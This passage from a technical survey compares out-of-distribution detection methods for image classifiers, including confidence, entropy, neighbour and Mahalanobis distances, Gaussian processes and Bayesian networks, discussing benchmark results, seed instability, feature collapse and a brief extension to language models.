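| Nearest neighbours | Distances to the closest training images, in pixels | High | As good as or better than the others on small images, near chance on large ones |
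| Monte Carlo dropout | Entropy of the average of seven predictions | High | Above the ensemble |
| Deep ensemble | Entropy of the average of five networks | High | Below dropout and nearest neighbours |

Shafaei and colleagues reported average accuracies between 60% and 78% and concluded that no method was ready for use on large images. The simplest method, the distance to the single nearest training image, beat both confidence and an ensemble on average, but that average includes the small images, where distances work well.

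The variety of the training images contributes to the decline, as well as the number of pixels. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 have the same number of images at the same size, but CIFAR100 has 100 classes instead of ten. Every method except nearest neighbours was considerably less accurate on CIFAR100. Nearest neighbours did better on STL10, which has ten classes, than on TinyImagenet, which has 200, even though STL10's images have more than twice as many pixels. A varied training set covers more of the space of images, so fewer unfamiliar images stand out from it.

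Pixel distances can also make a blank image look more familiar than a real photograph, a weakness that tests with noise can hide. Suppose each pixel is measured from its average over the training set, and two unrelated photographs each lie at a distance of 1 from the average image. The photographs are then about 1.41 apart, but a blank image equal to the average is only 1 from each. If a new photograph has no close match in the training set, the score will therefore rank it as less familiar than the blank. Blur and fog can also make an image look more familiar because they reduce contrast, while added noise makes it look less familiar.

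A more accurate classifier didn't give better detection either. The ResNets labelled an average of 95.1% of their source images correctly, compared with 91.8% for VGG, an older design, but confidence and the SVM on logits both detected outliers better with VGG. Shafaei and colleagues also tried a training loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, which lets a network give every class a low value. One-vs-all SVMs can reject distant inputs in a similar way, but this loss made the networks' detection worse on average.

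The SVM on logits learns to recognise outliers from examples of them and never classifies images, so it doesn't test the SVM in the toy plots. Shafaei and colleagues mentioned the one-class SVM with an RBF kernel but didn't test it. For the ensemble, they measured only the entropy of its average prediction, not the disagreement among its members, so its poor result doesn't show how Bregman Information would have done under the same protocol.

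### Similar and very different images

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared ordinary and Bayesian networks trained on at most 5,000 images. For CIFAR10, both kinds started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD images were photographs from CIFAR100, which resemble the training images, and three more distinct sets: house numbers, scenes and textures. The Bayesian scores average over 500 sampled networks. The table gives the AUROC.

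| Score | Value meant to mark unfamiliar input | CIFAR100 | House numbers | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary network | High | 0.827 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Entropy, Bayesian network | High | 0.834 | 0.911 | 0.934 | 0.969 |
| Largest logit, ordinary network | Low | 0.828 | 0.914 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Largest average logit, Bayesian network | Low | 0.848 | 0.930 | 0.951 | 0.976 |
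| Mutual information, Bayesian network | High | 0.784 | 0.790 | 0.608 | 0.564 |

Except for mutual information, every score found CIFAR100 the hardest set and textures the easiest. The practical difference is larger than the AUROC suggests. To catch 95% of the CIFAR100 images with the entropy of an ordinary network, a user would have to reject 54% of the CIFAR10 images. For textures, the figure is 17%. (Raina and Schmah call this FPR95 as well, but they treat OOD as the positive answer, so their values aren't comparable with FPR95 as defined earlier.)

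These results look better than expected from the theory of networks, but they don't contradict it. The theorems concern inputs scaled up without limit, and textures aren't far from photographs of animals and vehicles in that sense, even though they differ greatly from them. Pretraining on ImageNet may also have helped, because the networks had already learned from many kinds of photograph outside CIFAR10's ten classes.

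Mutual information, which measures how much the sampled networks' predictions differ, had the lowest AUROC of the five scores on all four sets. It was close to chance on textures, the easiest set for the other four scores. The sampled networks must have given similarly uncertain predictions for textures, so the average prediction was uncertain although the individual predictions hardly differed. Raina and Schmah blame the simple prior they used for the CIFAR10 networks. Another possible cause is that all 500 networks derive from the same pretrained weights and may differ too little.

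On handwritten digits, where Raina and Schmah used a more flexible prior and no pretraining, mutual information did nearly as well as entropy in most tests, and Bayesian averaging made a much larger difference. When the task was to distinguish digits from images of clothing, the entropy of an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.524 with 500 training images and 0.793 with 5,000, compared with 0.831 and 0.942 for the Bayesian network. When the task was to distinguish digits from characters in other alphabets, the Bayesian network trained on 500 images scored 0.991. The ordinary network scored 0.145, meaning it was usually more certain about the unfamiliar characters than about digits.

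Part of this gap may exist because the Bayesian network was a better classifier. With 500 images, it classified 92.6% of digits correctly and the ordinary network 84.2%. With 5,000 images, the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0%, but the gap in detection remained large. Raina and Schmah didn't include a deep ensemble of ordinary networks, so their results don't show whether averaging several of them would have been enough.

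These are small networks with little training data, so their scores shouldn't be taken as the best that prediction-based detection can achieve. For comparison, *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2023) lists the best results from a 2022 benchmark. With ImageNet as the training distribution, the best AUROC was 0.808 for similar images and 0.984 for very different ones. With CIFAR100, the two were almost equal, at 0.810 and 0.824, and plain confidence came second on the similar images with 0.801.

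### Random seeds and the ranking of methods

The best method in that benchmark led the second best by at most 0.025. Szyc and colleagues show that a lead of this size can depend on the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR10 ten times, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. They then ranked seven OOD scores for each network.

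The table gives FPR95, converted from the share of OOD images that each score rejected. The range is the difference between the best and worst seeds, in percentage points. Low confidence, a low maximum logit and a large distance indicate unfamiliar input.

| Score | House numbers: mean FPR95 | Range | Rank among seven | CIFAR100: mean FPR95 | Range | Rank among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
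| Confidence | 74.5% | 7.5 | 1st to 5th | 71.4% | 4.7 | 3rd |
| Largest logit | 76.8% | 9.7 | 2nd to 5th | 59.8% | 4.4 | 1st or 2nd |
| Nearest-neighbour distance on features | 80.7% | 46.7 | 2nd to 7th | 89.3% | 11.4 | 4th to 7th |

Scores from the network's outputs were much more stable than distances between its features. In tests against house numbers, the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour distance varied by 0.50 between seeds, enough to rank it best or worst of the seven. Szyc and colleagues suggest that training fixes the boundaries between classes fairly well but leaves the arrangement of features much freer.

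Even ten seeds may be too few to rank such methods. The nearest-neighbour distance had a standard deviation of 19.2 points against house numbers, so the standard error of its ten-seed mean is about 6 points, which is as large as the difference between its mean and that of confidence.

The similar images weren't always harder to reject in these tests. The largest-logit method accepted fewer CIFAR100 photographs than house numbers, the reverse of the order in Raina and Schmah's results. "Similar" describes how the images look to people, and a network may separate them by other properties.

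Small differences in design mattered too. Szyc and colleagues compared three public versions of ResNet that classified between 92.9% and 94.5% of CIFAR10 images correctly. The AUROC for telling CIFAR10 images from house numbers ranged from 0.766 to 0.894 using confidence, and from 0.701 to 0.890 using the largest logit. Stopping training a few epochs earlier or later also changed these results. Choosing a different random sample of the OOD images made almost no difference.

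This instability affects the earlier comparisons. The error bands around Gruber and Buettner's 7% and 14% measure variation across types of corruption, and Raina and Schmah's spreads measure variation across OOD datasets. Neither measures variation between seeds. A deep ensemble averages over several seeds, so its score should vary less than a single network's, but Szyc and colleagues didn't test one.

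### Errors in the test images

Some benchmark results are also misleading because the supposedly OOD images are in-distribution. *In or Out?* (2023) found that in some datasets commonly used to test detectors trained on ImageNet, more than half the images contain an object from an ImageNet class.

Suppose half of a test set has this fault, and a detector ranks every truly unfamiliar image above all the ordinary ones but can't distinguish the faulty images from ordinary ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 instead of 1, and its FPR95 is 47.5% instead of 0%. A worse detector that reacts to an irrelevant property of the whole test set, such as how its images were cropped, could score higher.

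*In or Out?* addresses this with a new dataset, NINCO, in which people checked every image for ImageNet classes. It comes with 17 sets of 400 simple artificial images that any good detector should reject. A detector fails a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images. Some detectors rejected most single-colour images but failed completely on black ones, which a real camera can easily produce.

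## Distance and kernel scores computed on a network's features

Shafaei and colleagues found that pixel distances detect unfamiliar images well when the images are small, but hardly better than chance when they are large. This is partly because distances become more alike as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose two inputs each have d independent coordinates drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Their squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of 2√(2d), so the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √(2/d). This ratio is 1 in two dimensions and about 0.026 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR10 image.

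With 3,072 such coordinates, two random points are typically 78 units apart, and a new point's nearest neighbour among 50,000 training points is still about 75 units away. An RBF kernel with γ = 1/3,072 gives that neighbour a similarity of 0.16 and the farthest training point 0.11, so all the training points look about equally similar to the new point.

Distance can reveal an unusual input even when the relative spread of distances is small. If all 3,072 coordinates of a new input have 10% more spread than usual, its squared distance from a training point rises by about 645, four times that squared distance's usual standard deviation of 157. Moving a single coordinate by five standard deviations adds only about 25. Distance therefore changes a lot when every pixel changes slightly, as with a change of contrast, but changes little when a few pixels change a lot. Neighbouring pixels are correlated,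 so real photographs have fewer effective dimensions than pixels. A bigger problem is that pixel distance doesn't measure what an image shows. A photograph of a cat moved a few pixels to one side can be far from the original.

The usual remedy is to train a network to classify the images, then compute the distance or kernel score on its features. This works mainly because training pulls images of the same class together and pushes the classes apart, so a familiar image usually has some training images much closer to it than the rest. Reducing the number of dimensions matters less, because a common ResNet still has 512 or 2,048 features, and with that many independent coordinates the relative spread would be only 0.06 or 0.03.

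### Votes among neighbours at every layer

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) compares a new image with the training images at every layer of a network. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training images with the most similar internal representations and collects their labels. The new image's nonconformity with a class is the number of these neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label.

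For each class, the method counts the image's neighbours that belong to other classes and compares this count with those of several hundred labelled images held out from training. The class's p-value is the share of held-out images whose count for their own class is at least as high. With four layers, for example, an image has 300 neighbours. If 60 of them are not threes, and 75 of 750 held-out images have a count of 60 or more, the p-value for "three" is 0.10. The method predicts the class with the highest p-value and reports that p-value as the prediction's credibility. Low credibility marks the input as unfamiliar.

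The method uses distances to find the neighbours, but credibility depends only on their labels. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst describe agreement among these labels as a proxy for the model's certainty. The score is therefore a nearest-neighbour vote, which can be unanimous however far the input is from the training data. Using several layers helps only if an unfamiliar image has neighbours from different classes at different layers.

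For a network trained on handwritten digits, images of letters had an average credibility of 6% and an average confidence of 33%. For one trained on house numbers, CIFAR10 photographs averaged 15% and 52%. The lower averages don't show that credibility is the better score, because the two scales aren't comparable. Confidence is above 80% for nearly all familiar images, whereas credibility is spread over the whole range, and up to about 5% of familiar images can have a credibility below 5%. A fair comparison requires a threshold for each score that accepts the same share of familiar images.

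Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues (2022) did this in *p-DkNN* and also proposed a new version of the method that uses the distances themselves. At each layer, p-DkNN finds an image's nearest neighbours in a labelled validation set and tests whether their average distance differs between classes. If so, pairwise tests show which classes are closer. The method corrects the resulting p-values for the number of tests and averages them over layers and classes. In p-DkNN a low p-value is evidence for a class, so the method abstains when even the lowest one is too high. It also abstains when the image lies too far outside the region enclosed by the validation images of the predicted class.

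The table gives the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images that each method accepted. The thresholds accepted about 96% of in-distribution images for digits and about 90% for the other training sets.

| Training images | OOD images | Confidence | Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | p-DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Letters | 20.0% | 23.5% | 18.2% |
| Digits | Clothing | 6.8% | 30.0% | 17.0% |
| Clothing | Letters | 77.4% | 41.4% | 40.5% |
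| Clothing | Digits | 74.8% | 44.1% | 16.1% |
| House numbers | CIFAR10 | 52.1% | 32.2% | 37.5% |
| House numbers | Traffic signs | 54.5% | 33.0% | 36.2% |
| Traffic signs | CIFAR10 | 16.9% | 28.1% | 26.9% |
| Traffic signs | House numbers | 21.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |

Credibility did slightly worse than plain confidence on digits and letters, the pair with averages of 6% and 33%. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors did better than confidence for two of the four training sets and worse for the other two.

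Dziedzic and colleagues showed where the vote fails by training a small network on three two-dimensional clusters, centred at (3, 3), (13, 3) and (5, 7), and testing it on a new cluster at (23, 3), ten units beyond the nearest one. With thresholds that accepted 96.5% of familiar points, both confidence and Deep k-Nearest Neighbors accepted every point in the new cluster, while p-DkNN accepted none. In a tight cluster at (8, 3), in the gap between two classes, confidence accepted 91.5% of points, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors 99.9% and p-DkNN none.

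In the far cluster, p-DkNN rejected points only through its check on distance from the predicted class. The statistical tests only measure whether one class is closer than another, and (23, 3) is clearly closer to the class at (13, 3). In a later comparison on images, Dziedzic and colleagues omitted the distance check, and p-DkNN did slightly worse than the older method on CIFAR10. They also warn that a strict version of p-DkNN can reject 10% of ordinary handwritten digits.

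### Distance to the nearest features

A simpler score uses only the distance to the neighbours, not their labels. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, average the cosine distance from an image's features to those of its ten nearest training images. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. They tested the score on a ResNet and on a Swin Transformer, a newer type of image classifier. The table gives the AUROC for four of their six pairs of datasets. High entropy or a high value of either distance indicates unfamiliar input.

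| Network | Training images | OOD images | Entropy | Mahalanobis distance | Neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 0.932 | 0.870 | 0.939 |
| ResNet | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.800 | 0.699 | 0.804 |
| ResNet | Clothing | Digits | 0.740 | 0.997 | 0.945 |
| ResNet | Roman numerals | Digits | 0.924 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
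| Swin Transformer | CIFAR100 | CIFAR10 | 0.956 | 0.913 | 0.957 |
| Swin Transformer | Clothing | Digits | 0.938 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Swin Transformer | Roman numerals | Digits | 0.930 | 0.995 | 0.996 |

In Kuan and Mueller's tests, scores based on features beat those based on predictions by a wide margin for images of clothing and digits. But when the network was trained on CIFAR100 and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR10, neighbour distance led entropy by at most 0.004. Szyc and colleagues found much larger differences between copies of one network trained from different random seeds, so a lead this small is weak evidence for Kuan and Mueller's conclusion that feature-based scores are reliably better.

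Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, score a new image by the distance from its feature vector to the k-th nearest stored vector. They first divide every vector, including the new one, by its length, so that only its direction matters. They set the threshold to accept 95% of in-distribution images. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is twice the cosine distance, so the neighbours rank in the same order under this score and Kuan and Mueller's.

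With an ImageNet network, leaving out the division by length raised the average FPR95 by 61 percentage points, because familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones. For example, two familiar images whose feature vectors point in the same direction but have lengths of 8 and 14 are 6 units apart. An unfamiliar image with a feature vector of length 3, at an angle of 60 degrees to a training image's vector of length 5, is only 4.4 units from that training image. After the division, the distances are 0 and 1, so the two familiar images are correctly ranked as the closer pair.

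Dividing features by their length also limits the distance between them to 2, whereas the distance from a raw input to its k-th neighbour grows without limit as the input moves away. If an input to a ReLU network is scaled up indefinitely, its features eventually grow in proportion, so their direction settles. If that direction matches a known class, the score will be low however far away the input is. The division also discards the length of the features, which carries some information about familiarity.

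Sun and colleagues tested the score on ResNets trained on ImageNet. The table gives FPR95 for four sets of OOD photographs. The energy score is the log-sum-exp of the logits, and a low value indicates that an input is unfamiliar. The last row uses a network trained with supervised contrastive learning, which directly rewards placing images of the same class close together.

| Score | Plants and animals | SUN scenes | Places | Textures | Average |
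|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 55.0% | 70.8% | 74.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Energy | 55.7% | 59.3% | 64.9% | 53.7% | 58.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.4% | 55.8% | 87.4% |
| Neighbour distance | 59.8% | 68.9% | 78.2% | 10.9% | 54.7% |
| Neighbour distance, contrastive training | 30.2% | 49.0% | 59.2% | 15.6% | 38.5% |

With ordinary training, neighbour distance has the best average only because it does so well on textures. On the other three sets the energy score did better, and on two of them even confidence did. Contrastive training accounts for most of the improvement on scenes, plants and animals. It lowered the average FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance even more, from 87.4% to 63.2%, but that is still worse than the energy score on an ordinary network.

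The gap between the two distances probably arises because the Mahalanobis distance treats the features of each class as a bell curve with the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested their features and found that they did not follow such a curve. The distance to the k-th neighbour requires no assumption about shape. It also doesn't need the whole training set. With 1% of the ImageNet training images, and k reduced in proportion, FPR95 rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

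Sun and colleagues also ran a one-class SVM on the features of a contrastively trained CIFAR10 network. Over several OOD sets, its average AUROC was 0.652 and its average FPR95 was 52.3%, compared with 0.979 and 11.1% for neighbour distance. The SVM therefore performed poorly despite good features, though a different kernel width might have changed the result.

### A Gaussian process on features

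*Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection with Gaussian Processes* (Chen, Sung and colleagues, 2024) fits one Gaussian process for each class, using only training images of that class. Each Gaussian process takes 32 features from an intermediate layer of a trained network and learns to predict the network's raw score for its class. On those training images, the scores are typically around 10.

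The kernel is an RBF kernel with a separate length-scale for each feature, and the prior mean is zero. As an image's features move away from those of the class, the predicted score therefore falls from about 10 to 0, and its variance rises to the prior variance. The detector measures both changes at once with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For two bell curves it is

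ln(σ/σ′) + (σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²) / (2σ²) − ½,

where μ′ and σ′ are the mean and standard deviation predicted for the new image and μ and σ those for a validation image. The final score is the average divergence from all the validation images of the predicted class, and a high value marks unfamiliar input. (Chen and colleagues' printed formula counts the logarithm twice, which makes little difference when the divergence is large.)

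The mean usually affects the divergence much more than the variance does. Suppose the prediction for a validation image has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A new image with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 has a divergence of 53. With a mean of 10 and the same standard deviation of 3, the divergence would be only 2.9. So this detector relies mostly on the predicted score's return to the prior mean, and much less on the posterior variance, which is the usual reason for recommending Gaussian processes.

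Chen and colleagues prove that, with the kernel settings fixed, the detector rejects any image whose scaled feature distance from the training images of its predicted class exceeds a bound. Like other guarantees for distant inputs, this one does not cover images closer than the bound. The length-scales come from fitting the scores, so the bound lies farther out when the scores hardly vary within a class.

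When the training images were handwritten digits, the detector's FPR95 was 24.4% for clothing and practically 0% for CIFAR10, house numbers and ImageNet photographs. When the training images were photographs from ten ImageNet classes, FPR95 ranged from 48.9% for one set of scenes to 82.2% for house numbers. The 32 features evidently separated digits from photographs much better than they separated some photographs from others.

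The AUROC values reported for the Gaussian process, from 0.56 to 0.98, cannot be compared with other methods' values. Each is the average of the share of in-distribution images accepted and the share of OOD images rejected, so it changes with the chosen threshold, whereas a true AUROC does not. The true values are probably higher. Some of the competing results also look wrong. The energy score has an AUROC between 0.02 and 0.10 on the ImageNet task, although Sun and colleagues measured 0.86 on theirs. Values so far below 0.5 suggest that someone reversed the score's direction. The experiment therefore shows that the detector can work on easy images, but not that it beats the alternatives.

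### Feature collapse

All these scores depend on unfamiliar images having unfamiliar features. Training doesn't ensure this, because it rewards a network only for telling the known classes apart. The network can therefore give unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, a problem researchers call feature collapse. In the two-cluster example, horizontal position alone separates blue from orange, so a network could learn only that feature. A point fifty units directly above the orange centre would then have the same feature as the centre itself. No distance or kernel score computed on that feature could flag the point, because the network has discarded the vertical position that makes it unusual.

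Li and colleagues trained a ResNet on three CIFAR10 classes, aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then tested it on photographs of dogs. To separate the three classes, the network had to learn features that distinguish cats from vehicles, and dogs largely share those features. It did not have to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. In a plot of the features, the dogs almost entirely overlapped the cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, even though the network correctly classified about 95% of images from its three training classes.

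Three methods are designed to prevent collapse by constraining the network during training. Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ) keeps one centre per class in feature space and scores an image by its RBF similarity to the nearest centre, so a low score marks unfamiliar input. It penalises outputs that change too little or too much when the input changes. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) and deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) instead limit how much each layer can stretch distances, and use an approximate Gaussian process as the output layer.

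Limiting how much a layer stretches distances can also limit how much it shrinks them, provided the network is residual. Such a layer computes x + g(x). If g changes by at most c units when x moves by one unit, and c is below 1, then

(1 − c)‖x − z‖ ≤ ‖(x + g(x)) − (z + g(z))‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − z‖.

The layer can't map two different inputs to the same point, because g can cancel only part of the difference between them. An ordinary layer without the added x has no lower limit on how close together it can map them.

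The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers can shrink a distance by a factor of about 1,000 or stretch it by a factor of 58. Two inputs fifty units apart could have features only 0.05 apart. The inequality also requires the input and output to have the same number of dimensions. A network that turns 3,072 pixel values into 512 features has to map some different inputs to the same features.

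More importantly, these constraints preserve distances between raw inputs. Those distances are meaningful on a plane, which fits the engineering tutorial's result that SNGP was uncertain far from two clusters while an ordinary network with a Gaussian process on its features was not. For photographs, the features were meant to replace raw distances. A network that preserved those distances perfectly would give a shifted photograph of a cat unfamiliar features and bring back the concentration of distances. The features should collapse differences in position and lighting but keep the difference between a cat and a dog. A bound on stretching applies equally to both kinds of difference.

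### The objection from Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that these failures come from the whole approach, and that a better distance or a better-behaved network wouldn't fix them. A distance between features measures whether the network represents an input in an unusual way, while confidence and entropy measure whether the network is uncertain which known class to assign. Neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. The three can coincide, but training a classifier doesn't ensure that they do.

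Their example of inputs on a line shows how much it helps to know where the OOD inputs lie. With the training inputs centred at 0 and the OOD inputs at 2, scoring inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.855. Someone who knew that the OOD inputs lay to the right could use position as the score and reach 0.921. But if the OOD inputs were centred at −2 instead, that score would drop to 0.079, while distance would still give 0.855. The training data alone can't determine which score is better.

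The same problem arises in feature space, which has hundreds of directions. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and reduced their features to the main directions of variation in the familiar and OOD images combined. They kept whichever number of directions, from 32 to 256, gave the best Mahalanobis AUROC. This improved AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best choice for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a user can't make this choice without knowing what unfamiliar images to expect.

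They also trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of familiar and OOD features. Even this classifier couldn't fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from similar classes that are absent from the training data. They call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses the features. This claim is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss differences that a distance would find. For example, if familiar points form two clusters on a line and OOD points lie in the gap between them, no single cut-off separates the two groups, but distance to the nearest training point does.

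Scores based on uncertainty make errors on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was around 0.6. Confidence on unfamiliar striped textures was about as high as on familiar photographs. Over 14 networks and three OOD sets, confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

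### Proposed remedies and the earlier evidence

Li and colleagues tested several ways around the problem. Adding the Mahalanobis score to confidence helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere. Training a CIFAR10 network to be uncertain on auxiliary images improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of the known classes. Adding a "none of these" class worked only for outliers similar to the examples used to train that class. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.

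Larger networks were better at detecting out-of-distribution images. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of confidence was 83.2% for a small ResNet and 56.2% for DINOv2 ViT-G, a very large network pretrained on images from the internet. The linear classifier still had more than 5% error on the larger network's features. Pretraining on many kinds of images pushes a network to learn differences that its final classes don't require, which directly reduces feature collapse but doesn't remove it.

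Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the features of each ImageNet class, as is done for the Mahalanobis distance, then gradually replaced its measured shape with a sphere. The fit to familiar images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD improved at every step. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the training features hardly vary, and in this test those directions evidently weren't the informative ones. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results, where the Mahalanobis distance performed far worse than the distance to neighbours.

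The argument about epistemic uncertainty doesn't apply to every model. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer on the features of a ResNet and found that it became worse at detecting out-of-distribution images as the training set grew, because the plausible weights converged on a single answer. That happens to a model with a fixed number of weights. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and fixed settings keeps its prior variance far from the training images, however many there are. But if the network gives a dog the same features as a cat, more data will make the Gaussian process more certain about the dog.

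Sun and colleagues' result is in effect a partial answer to the claim that density is the wrong quantity. They prove that if OOD features are equally likely to fall anywhere that familiar features are rare, a threshold on neighbour distance gives the same decisions as the best possible rule, computed from estimated densities. This assumption supplies the distribution of OOD features that Li and colleagues say is missing. It is reasonable when nothing is known about which OOD inputs to expect, but plainly false when their features fall where familiar ones are common, as when dogs get features like those of cats.

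The strength of the objection depends on the definition of OOD. It holds in full if the task is to tell whether an input probably came from a different distribution. If the task is to recognise inputs that are improbable under the training distribution, the objection becomes a practical one about whether the features preserve the relevant differences. The features clearly do so for textures and for digits among clothing, but much less for new classes that resemble the training classes.

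### Text and language models

In one test on text, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on sentence pairs like those in its training data. They also gave it pairs from image captions and pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. Four scores based on its logits had an FPR95 of 95% to 96% on the captions, which is what a random score would achieve, and 83% to 88% on the Wikipedia pairs.

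The captions may not need to be rejected. They come from a different source, but the three possible answers are still valid for them, so BART may have been confident and correct. The test also used only BART's outputs, so it doesn't show whether distances between its activations, the internal representations that correspond to an image network's features, would separate the sources.

Neighbour, Mahalanobis and Gaussian process scores need only vectors, so a user can compute them on a language model's activations just as on image features. But nobody stores the activations for all the text a large language model learned from, so in practice a user would store them for a smaller reference set, such as past questions to a customer service system. A large distance then shows only that a question is unlike the reference set, and the model may still have seen thousands of similar questions in training.
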